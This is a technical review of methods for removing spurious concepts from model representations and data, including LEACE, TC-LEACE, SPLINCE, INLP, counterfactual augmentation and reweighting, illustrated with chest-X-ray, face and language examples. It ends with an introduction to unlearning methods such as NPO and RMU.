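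In general, imputation gives an AUROC of ½ + |β|/2. If the representation contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides, no probe can exceed this value. A higher score is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, but a lower one does not rule it out.

### Why an eraser cannot block both routes

Suppose an eraser has removed conditional leakage at least from the averages. The erased representation then has mean *m*₁ for patients with a pneumothorax and *m*₀ for those without, regardless of the tube. It follows that

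mean with a tube = 0.8*m*₁ + 0.2*m*₀,

mean without a tube = 0.2*m*₁ + 0.8*m*₀,

difference = 0.6(*m*₁ − *m*₀) = β(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, *m*₁ must equal *m*₀, so no linear probe can predict pneumothorax better than a constant guess. If a linear probe can still predict the diagnosis from the representation, then a linear probe can also predict better than a constant guess whether a patient has the tube, either across all patients or among those with the same diagnosis.

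A more thorough eraser does not avoid the conflict. He and colleagues also prove a version of the result for complete independence, which covers nonlinear probes. If the representation is independent of the tube and β is not zero, any score computed from the representation that carries information about the diagnosis also carries information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

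A small example shows what LEACE does in this situation. Let *W* and *Z* each be +1 or −1 with equal chance, keep β at 0.6, and let the representation be the pair (*W*, *Z*). Its covariance with *Z* is (0.6, 1), and LEACE maps it to (*W* − 0.6*Z*, 0). The first coordinate now has four possible values:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| No pneumothorax | −1.6 | −0.4 |

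Patients with and without a tube both average zero, as LEACE guarantees. But anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can still tell exactly whether the patient has a tube. A nonlinear probe can detect the tube without the diagnosis, because each of the four combinations of tube and diagnosis has a different value.

Erasure also makes pneumothorax harder to detect. The two most common kinds of patient are those with both pneumothorax and a tube and those with neither. Erasure reduces the distance between their first coordinates from 2 to 0.8, and pairs with one patient of each kind make up 64 per cent of the pairs that a pneumothorax detector has to rank. If the first coordinate also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, its AUROC for pneumothorax falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

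### Erasing the concept within each task group

The covariance between a representation and *Z* has two parts. One is the average covariance among cases with the same *W*, and the other arises because *W* is correlated with both. In the example without noise, the total covariance of (0.6, 1) splits into (0, 0.64) within the diagnosis groups and (0.6, 0.36) due to the diagnosis. LEACE removes both parts, so it also removes some of the information about the diagnosis.

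He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which applies the same least-squares formula to the covariances within the groups. It removes at most two directions when the task and the concept each have two values. In the example, it maps (*W*, *Z*) to (*W*, 0.6*W*). The diagnosis is unchanged, and the second coordinate keeps only what the diagnosis predicts about the tube.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labeled for both the task and the concept, but applying it to new cases requires neither label. On the data used for fitting, it guarantees linear guardedness within each task group. The tradeoff is a loss of linear guardedness over the whole population, because the method is designed to leave imputation possible.

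He and colleagues first compared the two erasers on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. The value of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.68 and was highest for smiling and high cheekbones. The representations came from four pretrained image models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE). The team fitted each eraser on photographs of one group of people, trained probes to detect the concept using photographs of a second group, and tested the probes on a third.

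After LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new people, their average AUROC was 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, while nonlinear probes reached 0.863 to 0.903. Among faces with the same task label, the average AUROC was 0.860 to 0.900. Measured as AUROC above chance, 91.5 to 97.3 per cent of the conditional leakage remained after LEACE.

Correlation can't explain most of that leakage, because |β| was at most about 0.11 in two thirds of the pairs. The main cause must be the nonlinear information that LEACE does not remove. Correlation matters more for linear probes. A linear probe given both CLIP's representations and the task label predicted the concept with an average AUROC of 0.579, which rose to 0.619 in the most strongly correlated third of pairs.

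Erasure also damaged the task more as correlation increased. In that third, pairs of faces that differed in the concept accounted for a loss of 0.031 to 0.039 AUROC in linear task probes, compared with 0.011 to 0.014 over all 85 pairs. The team could predict this loss from the original representations to within about 0.003 on average, so a developer can estimate it before erasing anything.

### The chest-tube case

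The second experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, with representations from RAD-DINO. A pneumothorax was visible in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without. This makes β about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886. The table gives AUROCs, and those for the tube come from whichever probe was stronger, linear or nonlinear.

| What the probe predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
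|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Untreated pneumothorax or neither condition nor tube, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A hospital could easily have approved this version for release anyway, because a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, and the best probe on new patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

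The last row matters most for removing the tube as a shortcut. A classifier that relies on the tube misses patients with an untreated pneumothorax, and LEACE made these patients harder for a linear probe to detect. It hurt detection of treated patients even more. About 73 per cent of the total loss came from pairs of images in which only one showed a tube, as the small example would suggest.

TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, with nearly the same conditional leakage as LEACE. Its linear guarantee weakens on new patients when one combination of labels is rare. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 for estimating a direction among 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the representations to be released, linear probes for the tube fell to 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnosis groups, compared with 0.564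 and 0.530 after LEACE. TC-LEACE doesn't stop nonlinear probes, which still reached 0.655.

TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE also depends on a strong correlation. For the most correlated third of the face pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss from pairs that differed in the concept. For the least correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE. After correction for multiple comparisons, the improvement over all 85 pairs failed the test the team had fixed in advance.

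Another method in the same study, post-hoc orthogonalisation, made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It uses each patient's own tube label to subtract the average difference between patients with and without a tube. Part of that difference comes from the pneumothorax, so the subtraction sets tube patients apart from others in their diagnosis group. Within these groups, a nonlinear probe's AUROC for the tube rose from 0.877 on the original representations to 0.944.

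### Preserving the task while erasing the concept

SPLINCE answers the same trade-off differently. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep linear guardedness and add a second requirement, that the covariance between the representation and the task label must not change. For a linear map *P*, the two conditions are

*P* Cov(*x*, *Z*) = 0 and *P* Cov(*x*, *W*) = Cov(*x*, *W*).

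Among the maps that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE changes the representations least. Such a map exists unless the two covariances point in the same direction or, with several labels, share a direction.

Holstege and colleagues compared LEACE and SPLINCE on predicting from short biographies whether the subject was a professor, using data in which profession and gender matched 90 per cent of the time. LEACE kept only 7 per cent of the squared length of the task covariance, while SPLINCE kept all of it.

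However, preserving covariance does not necessarily preserve more information. In the small example, SPLINCE maps (*W*, *Z*) to (*W* − 0.6*Z*)/0.64 × (1, 0.6). This is the same mixture of diagnosis and tube that LEACE leaves behind, rescaled to restore its original covariance with the diagnosis. The tube is as easy to detect as it was after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that retraining a linear classifier on the erased representations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives identical predictions for LEACE and SPLINCE.

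The choice matters when the retraining does use regularisation, or when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model. In one test, the team tried to stop Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" by occupational stereotype ("plumber") while keeping factual gender ("waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in a profession's male stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79. The factor for factual gender was originally 15.71. LEACE reduced it to 12.14, while SPLINCE raised it to 24.27, increasing the model's use of factual gender by about half rather than just preserving it. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE reduced the factor for factual gender from 19.02 to 13.43, and LEACE reduced it to 7.68.

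Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE. SPLINCE's accuracy fell as they applied it to more layers on a test of which profession a pronoun refers to. The methods were indistinguishable after retraining with all 28 professions in the biography data, where the link between profession and gender is weaker.

An independent comparison also found LEACE and SPLINCE nearly equivalent under a strong correlation. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) erased the background from representations of waterbirds and landbirds, 95 per cent of which appeared on their usual background in training. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 56.5 to 13.7 per cent with either method. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, fell only from 89.0 to 85.7 per cent, so it would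 not have revealed the failure.

Pont and Garth then trained a small network to rearrange the representation before erasure, so that removing the background would remove less information about the bird. This raised worst-group accuracy after LEACE to 74.5 per cent, but linear probes fitted separately for each kind of bird could still predict the background. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect prediction, they scored 85.7 on the original representations, 72.4 after LEACE and 60.8 after rearrangement and LEACE. For gender among surgeons and nurses, the corresponding scores were 98.6, 95.1 and 95.8. Conditional leakage persisted despite the better separation, as the proof shows it must when an eraser keeps both the task signal and linear guardedness.

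### When the probe itself uses the wrong features

INLP and adversarial methods have a further problem because they use a trained probe to identify what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a probe can use features of the task even when features of the concept alone would give perfect accuracy.

A probe trained to detect a concept can also rely on a task feature, as an example with four points shows. Describe each point by a concept feature *p* and a task feature *t*. Two points with the concept are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of *p* classifies all four correctly, but the nearest points are only 1 away from the boundary. The sign of *p* + *t* also classifies them correctly, and every point is about 1.41 away. Training that maximizes the margin, the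 distance from the boundary to the nearest point, therefore produces the probe that uses both features. Logistic regression eventually does this on data that a line can separate.

If INLP projects out this probe's direction, the task feature *t* becomes (*t* − *p*)/2, which includes the concept feature *p*. A task classifier that used only *t* now also depends on the concept. Further rounds remove more directions and may eventually leave nothing useful.

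To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with a single value of the concept, so the concept could not help them predict the label. A good removal method should leave such a classifier's predictions unchanged. One task was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the concept. INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero.

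Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy, because the classifier may already rely more on the unwanted concept than it did before removal. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80 per cent of examples, accuracy began to drop at the 27th step of the experiment. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

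Adversarial training, which teaches a network its task while training it to prevent a probe from predicting the concept, also failed. It reduced reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and it caused a classifier that had not relied on them to start relying on them. Probe accuracy could not reveal this failure, because a probe can predict a correlated concept better than chance from task features alone.

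These results undermine amnesic probing, a test that removes a concept and takes any loss of performance as evidence that the model relied on it. The loss may come from damage to other features. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that erasers built from group means avoid much of this damage. They removed grammatical relations between words from BERT's representations and measured how often the model still predicted words correctly:

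| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP did less harm than random deletion of the same size, so we can't tell from its result whether BERT relied on grammar. Removing grammar with mean projection or LEACE did clearly more harm than random deletion. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model, accuracy rose to about 97 per cent after mean projection or LEACE but only 87 per cent after INLP, compared with 94.1 per cent originally.

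Group means solve the problem of excess damage but not the problem of correlation. In the diagnosis example, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate depends on *W* alone. After LEACE, the same classifier depends on *W* − 0.6*Z*, so LEACE fails the check that Kumar and colleagues propose. This happens even without a trained probe, because the difference between the group means already contains part of the diagnosis. TC-LEACE passes in this example because it leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

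*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the concept and task directions together and requires them to be perpendicular, to avoid mixing them. This can protect the task, but Holstege and colleagues note that methods of this kind give up linear guardedness. If the two directions are perpendicular and the labels are correlated, removing only the concept direction leaves the task direction, which still helps predict the concept.

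Kumar and colleagues suggest counterfactual augmentation as an alternative. It breaks the correlation in the data, so there is no need to separate the concept from the task afterwards with an eraser. Its success depends on whether the edits to the data capture every aspect of the concept.

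## Changing the training data so that a shortcut stops working

A classifier learns to detect chest tubes because they help it predict the diagnosis. Developers can prevent this by changing the training data until tubes and diagnoses are no longer correlated. The model may still represent the tube, but using it no longer improves predictions on the training data.

### How each change breaks the correlation

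Suppose a hospital has 100 chest X-rays, half of them showing a pneumothorax. In 90 of the 100, the patient has both a pneumothorax and a tube, or neither. Suppose also that patients with a tube always lie down for the X-ray and other patients always stand, so the patient's position is a perfect proxy for the tube.

One kind of counterfactual augmentation flips the concept and keeps the label. An editor copies each X-ray, adds or removes a tube, leaves everything else unchanged and gives the copy the original diagnosis. This reverses whether the tube matches the diagnosis, so it matches in 90 of the 100 originals but only 10 of the 100 copies. Across all 200 images, the tube matches the diagnosis half the time, so the tube alone predicts the diagnosis no better than chance.

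But the patient's position is the same in the copy as in the original. It matches the diagnosis in 90 originals and 90 copies, or 180 of 200 images, so the model can learn to rely on position instead of the tube. A test that adds or removes only the tube would then find no reliance on the tube. But on real patients, the model would make the same mistakes as before, including missing an untreated pneumothorax.

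Another kind of augmentation flips the label and keeps the concept. The editor makes a healthy lung look collapsed, or a collapsed one look healthy, and reverses the diagnosis. The tube and the position stay the same, so each now matches the diagnosis in 90 of the 100 originals and 10 of the 100 copies, which is half of all the images. This works even if nobody noticed that position was a clue.

However, label-flipping edits also stop any real sign of disease that the editor overlooks from predicting the diagnosis. A collapsed lung typically shows a thin line at its edge and no blood vessels beyond that line. Suppose each sign matches the diagnosis in 95 of the 100 originals, and the editor changes only the line in the copies. The line then matches in 190 of the 200 images, but the vessels match in only 100 (95 originals and 5 copies), which makes them as useless to the model as the tube.

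*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) either removes the object from a photograph and changes the label, or removes the background and keeps the label.

Rebalancing changes how much each image counts without altering the images. The hospital sorts its X-rays into four groups: 45 with a tube and a pneumothorax, 45 with neither, 5 with only a tube and 5 with only a pneumothorax. If each of the ten X-rays where the tube and diagnosis don't match counts nine times, all four groups have equal weight. The tube then matches the diagnosis in half the total weight. The patient's position does too, because these are real patients whose position goes with their tube.

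The table shows how often each feature matches the diagnosis after each change, assuming the signs of disease are equally reliable in all four groups.

| Feature | Original data | Flip the tube | Flip the diagnosis by editing the line | Reweight the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Patient's position | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Line at the lung's edge | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
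| Missing blood vessels | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% |

Reweighting looks best here, but it puts half the total weight on the ten X-rays where the tube doesn't match the diagnosis. A standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, the 100 reweighted X-rays are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones. If the tube matched the diagnosis 98 per cent of the time, 1,000 X-rays reweighted in the same way would be equivalent to about 78. If it always matched, there would be no exceptions to reweight.

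Two common methods build on this idea. GroupDRO trains the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst, and DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data. GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example, but DFR needs labels only for the smaller balanced set.

### Edits written by people

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 film reviews so that each one's verdict, and so its label, was reversed. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "thoroughly captivating" thriller to a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. After checks, 2,440 reviews had a usable revision, and 1,707 of these pairs of original and revised reviews went into the training set.

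A simple linear classifier trained on the original reviews correctly classified 80.0 per cent of new original reviews but only 51.0 per cent of revised ones. When trained on revised reviews alone, it correctly classified 91.2 per cent of revised reviews and 58.3 per cent of originals. Training on both kinds gave an accuracy of 83.7 per cent on originals and 87.3 per cent on revised reviews. In the original reviews, "romantic" had been a strong sign of a positive verdict and "horror" of a negative one. The workers who revised the reviews had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data these words appeared equally often with both verdicts and no longer helped the classifier predict them.

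BERT depended less on such words. It scored 82.2 per cent on revised reviews when trained only on original ones, and 95.1 per cent when trained on both. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, adding revisions lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on film reviews but raised it by 5.1 points on Amazon product reviews and 3.6 on tweets.

Kaushik and colleagues did the same for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Models can often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the sentences had habits such as using "nobody" in contradictions. A classifier that saw only hypotheses was right 60.2 per cent of the time after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0 per cent after training on the same number of pairs, most of them revised.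 After training on revised pairs alone, it did no better than always picking the most common answer.

The whole project cost about $10,800. The edits left detectable traces, and BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time. A model could in principle use such traces to treat edited text differently.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proved for a simple linear model that augmentation can be worse than doing nothing if editors leave too much of the real evidence unchanged. For example, suppose the real and spurious features are equally informative, and the edits change features that carry a quarter of the real signal. In their set-up, the mean squared difference between the model's scores and an ideal model's is then 0.30, compared with 0.17 without augmentation.

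They then sorted the human edits for the inference task by type, such as inserting words, swapping single words or adding a negation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on one type at a time and tested it on all of them. A model trained on insertions correctly classified 79.3 per cent of new insertions. It scored 67.8 per cent on single-word swaps and 55.0 per cent on negations, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 75.2 per cent and 69.3 per cent.

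With the number of examples fixed, training on more types of edit improved accuracy on a different inference dataset, MNLI. But even with all the types included, augmentation did not always beat ordinary data. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with either, while RoBERTa scored 70.0 per cent with augmentation and 73.8 per cent with ordinary data. A better pretrained model may already use much of the evidence that the edits are meant to teach models to use.

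Human editors can also strengthen a shortcut. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and negation predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 55.7 per cent for models trained with the edited data and 63.3 per cent for models trained without it.

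### Edits written by models

Language models have made edits much cheaper and easier to target at specific shortcuts. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, searched an inference dataset for two-word phrases that predict the answer, such as "nobody is", which appeared in 1,784 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premise so that the answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A rewrite went into the data only if two models both approved it. In the resulting pairs, exactly half of the hypotheses containing "nobody is" were contradictions.

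Kaushik and colleagues had already asked people to edit premises in this way. What was new was the automated search for phrases and the scale, with 14,631 rewritten training examples. Román Jaimes measured consistency, the share of pairs in which a model gets both the original and its rewritten copy right. Fine-tuning a small model on the pairs raised its consistency from 63.5 to 81.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary examples from 89.4 to 84.1 per cent. When each pass through the pairs also included an equal number of freshly drawn ordinary examples, consistency was still 81.0 per cent and accuracy on ordinary examples was 88.4 per cent.

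These results don't resolve the problem that Joshi and He found. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs and targeted the same kinds of phrase, so the gain in consistency may not extend to other kinds of edits. The process also never rewrote a pair to make the answer neutral, which halved the share of neutral examples among the pairs.

Finding the shortcut is also becoming easier to automate. In *UNMASK* (2026), one language model reads batches of training texts and suggests surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. For each pattern, it writes a short test that a computer can run on any text. A second model then edits texts to check whether the pattern affects the classifier. *CoBA* (2025) targets several correlations at once by having a model break a text into simple statements, change some of them and write a new text from the result. It also found that examples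 generated to correct one model may not help another. *SALAD* (2025) notes that many methods based on language models still need a person or another model to check the edits.

For images, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, combine editing with a check on what each edit changed:

1. They compute an image's representation with a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed.
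2. They move the representation along a direction that encodes one concept, as far as the most extreme value found in real images.
3. An image generator turns the edited representation back into a picture.
4. A "teacher", usually a classifier trained on data without the shortcut, judges what has changed. If the edit altered the feature that should decide the label, they discard the picture. If it altered only the shortcut, they add the picture to the training data with its original label.
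5. They fine-tune the classifier on the enlarged set.

On a simple synthetic task, this method produced about 48 edited images a second, compared with about 0.02 for the strongest earlier method. It can also search for shortcuts by testing which directions change the classifier's answer. Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut by training a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on data in which only the fireboats had water jets. The method ranked the water jet first among 6,144 candidate directions. After correction, accuracy on images without a jet rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent.

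### Data edits and projection on the same shortcut

The same study compared edited images with projection, which removes a direction from the representation. In the first task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the shortcut. In the second, it had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with sex as the shortcut. In both tasks, the shortcut matched the label in 98 per cent of the training images but only half of the test images.

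Bender and colleagues first compute average group accuracy, *A*. This is the plain average of the accuracies in each combination of label and shortcut, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. They then report

gain = 100 × (*A* after − *A* before) / (1 − *A* before),

the percentage of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy that a correction closes. A classifier that improves from 60 to 80 per cent has a gain of 50.

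The classifier was linear and used a fixed representation. For projection, the team removed the shortcut's direction from that representation and retrained the classifier. Counterfactual images gave a gain of 84.7 points on the brightness task and 70.6 on the hair task, while projection gave 53.4 and 22.6. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain differences of 31 and 48 points. When the team repeated the counterfactual correction four times with another kind of classifier, the gains had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

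The team's explanation is that a pretrained model encodes each concept redundantly, in several directions. Removing one direction leaves the others, whereas editing an image alters all of them at once, so the classifier learns to ignore the concept wherever it appears. This is plausible, but the comparison does not rule out other explanations.

Whether a projection removes a redundantly encoded concept depends on which direction it removes. Suppose two coordinates of a representation each equal the concept plus independent noise. If a developer deletes only the first coordinate, the classifier can still use the second. But the difference between the group means has equal components along both coordinates, and projecting out that direction leaves only the difference between the two noise terms, which contains no information about the concept. So if this kind of redundancy were the only problem,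 an eraser built from group means, such as LEACE, would fix it.

The result also depends on which direction is removed. For the hair task, Bender and colleagues fitted directions for hair colour and sex together and required them to be perpendicular. Because the two labels are correlated, removing the direction for sex leaves some linear information about sex behind. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tested another shortcut in celebrity photographs, a timestamp printed mostly on pictures of blond people. A perpendicular direction made the classifier more robust in that case and did less collateral damage than the original one. The best direction evidently varies from case to case, so a poor result with one direction is weak evidence of redundancy.

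The two methods also used different retraining data. After projection, the classifier was retrained on images in which the shortcut was right 98 per cent of the time, so any remaining trace of it still helped predict the labels. The counterfactual images made the shortcut less useful for prediction.

Projection can also fail even when it removes all linear information about the unwanted concept. LEACE failed this way on Pont and Garth's waterbirds, most likely because erasing the background also erased information about the bird.

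Finally, the counterfactual method relied on a teacher model trained on unbiased data. In tests with a different classifier, the team replaced this teacher with a person who judged whole directions instead of single images. The gain hardly changed on the brightness task but fell from 32.7 to 20.9 on the hair task. If the linear classifier's gain on hair fell by the same proportion, it would still be about 45, twice the gain from projection. The teacher therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the method's advantage on faces.

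### When reweighting is enough

With so few exceptions in the data, reweighting did worse than projection. On the brightness task, with an image network trained from scratch, the reweighting methods GroupDRO and DFR had gains of 20.8 and 2.0. Projecting out a direction estimated from labelled examples gave 56.2, and counterfactual images gave 80.1. Counterfactual images can help even when there are no exceptions. Bender and colleagues also trained a tumour classifier on data in which the hospital always predicted the diagnosis. Counterfactual images gave an average gain of 35.0 over four runs, though with a standard deviation of 10.

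Reweighting works much better when the correlation is a little weaker. In the usual waterbird data, about 5 per cent of the training images show a bird on the wrong background. Wang and Lu found that GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 75.8 to 91.0 per cent, and DFR raised it to 89.8. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7 to only 68.9 per cent on pictures of cars with two shortcuts, a background and an object beside the car.

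A model can have good worst-group accuracy and still rely on the shortcut. Wang and Lu also measured how far a model's predictions were from those for the same image without the cue, so a lower score means the cue has less influence. For the waterbirds, the score was 0.89 after ordinary training and still 0.64 after GroupDRO. The reweighted model classified far more birds correctly on unusual backgrounds, but the background still affected its predictions.

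To see how a cue keeps its influence, Wang and Lu ran a classifier on an image with the cue and on a copy without it. One layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location in the original image's run with those from the copy's run. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction. From a median of 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and type of network, the replacement made little difference. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. They call this lock-in, and it occurred in 86 to 93 per cent of the cases they tested.

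Lock-in is also a kind of redundancy, but across locations in the image. The projection that Bender and colleagues tested acts on a single vector for the whole image, so lock-in can't directly explain why the projection did poorly. In vision transformers, one of the two network types, part of the effect may come from the test. These networks keep a summary of the whole image separate from the values at each location, and the swap doesn't change that summary. Once the summary contains information about the background, replacing the values at the background's location can't remove it.

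Deleting the cue from the images at test time raised worst-group accuracy on waterbirds to 85.7 per cent, less than training with GroupDRO did, and lowered accuracy on birds with their usual background from 98.1 to 93.0 per cent. Wang and Lu's method leaves the image unchanged and replaces the model's internal values at the cue's location before lock-in. It raised worst-group accuracy to 93.8 per cent and lowered the cue's influence to 0.14. However, they trained it to match predictions for images without the cue, which favours it on the influence measure. It also needs a map of where the cue is in every image.

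### Gender bias before and after fine-tuning

For gender bias, the closest comparison pits augmentation against a method that retrains a model's weights, rather than against projection. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They trained the models to give both answers equal probability, while penalising changes in their responses to neutral prompts. This reduced the gap between the two probabilities by 85 to 93 per cent in three models. Ordinary unlearning, which only made the stereotyped answer less likely and the other more likely, overshot in two of them, and Gemma 2 chose the non-stereotyped answer every time.

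The team then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. To augment the data, they copied each person's record, flipped the gender in the copy and adjusted related entries so that the copy still made sense. The table shows the remaining gap between women and men on the income task, measured by equalised odds. This measure compares how often the model predicts a high income for women and men with the same true outcome, and zero means there is no gap.

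| Model | No correction | Unlearning before fine-tuning | Augmented task data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.315 | 0.280 | 0.315 | 0.280 |
| Phi-3 | 0.399 | 0.362 | 0.305 | 0.295 |

Some of the benefit of unlearning survived fine-tuning on a new task, but the gap on the income task shrank by only 7 to 11 per cent, far less than the fall in stereotyped answers would suggest. Augmentation did almost nothing for Llama and Gemma, but for Phi it worked better than unlearning when each was used alone. On a small set of credit records, unlearning nearly doubled Llama's gap, from 0.130 to 0.240. Arzaghi and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its accuracy on the test data, which makes small differences less reliable.

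Combining the methods worked best when the language model stayed fixed and only a simple classifier on top of it was trained. Without correction, the shares of women and men predicted to have a job differed by 0.071 to 0.084. Either method alone reduced this difference modestly, but together they cut it to between 0.014 and 0.016. Fine-tuning the language models too removed most of this advantage. For Llama, the difference was 0.051 without correction and 0.050 with both methods.

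These measures may understate what augmentation does. Flipping gender in the records trains a model to treat a man and an otherwise identical woman alike. But the men and women in the data also differ in occupation and working hours, which are proxies for gender, like the patient's position in the X-ray example. A model that ignores gender can still produce a gap between men and women by using these proxies.

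The experiments don't show whether the effect of augmentation lasts, because the team augmented the same data that they used for the final task. A fairer test would follow the design in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), which corrects a model while training it on one dataset and then fine-tunes it on another without any correction. The effect of erasure may not last either. In the biography experiment by Belrose and colleagues, refitting the classifier on the erased representations was enough to remove most of the improvement from LEACE.

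If the new data contains the old correlation, fine-tuning rewards the shortcut again, whichever method removed it the first time. Developers can rebalance or augment each new dataset, but only if they know which correlation to look for. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require this knowledge. The method looks for the unwanted direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, then stops the model from learning the correlation but leaves its representation of the concept available for other uses.

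## Removing dangerous knowledge by altering internal activations

To erase the concept of a chest tube from an X-ray model, a developer needs to label each image as showing a tube or not. Knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon consists of thousands of facts and procedures, which one such label can't capture. Labelling passages as virology or not virology and applying LEACE would target the topic, which the model needs to recognise in order to decline a question, and would leave most of the differences between virology passages intact.

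A fact may also be absent from the representations until a prompt calls for it. When a language model completes "The World Health Organization was founded in", its weights supply the year partway through the calculation. If an eraser removes the year from the representation for this prompt, the weights can still supply it for another, so unlearning changes the weights.

The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It adjusts the weights to make the forget data less probable, usually while ordinary training continues on the retain data. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can keep pushing until the model breaks. Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits the pressure. Let π(*x*) be the probability that the model now gives a forget text *x*, and π₀(*x*) the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO minimises the average of

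(2/β) log(1 + (π(*x*)/π₀(*x*))^β),

where β controls how the pressure fades. Once π(*x*) is far below π₀(*x*), the ratio is close to zero and lowering it further gains almost nothing.

RMU and circuit breaking set a training target for the model's activations, the numbers that make up its representations, whereas gradient ascent and NPO set one only for its output.

### RMU, circuit breaking and ELM

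Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, together with the WMDP questions. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations at one chosen layer of the model during unlearning, and *h*₀(*x*) those of the original model. RMU picks a random direction *u* at the start, keeps it fixed, and minimises

*L* = average over forget data of ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² + α × average over retain data of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖².

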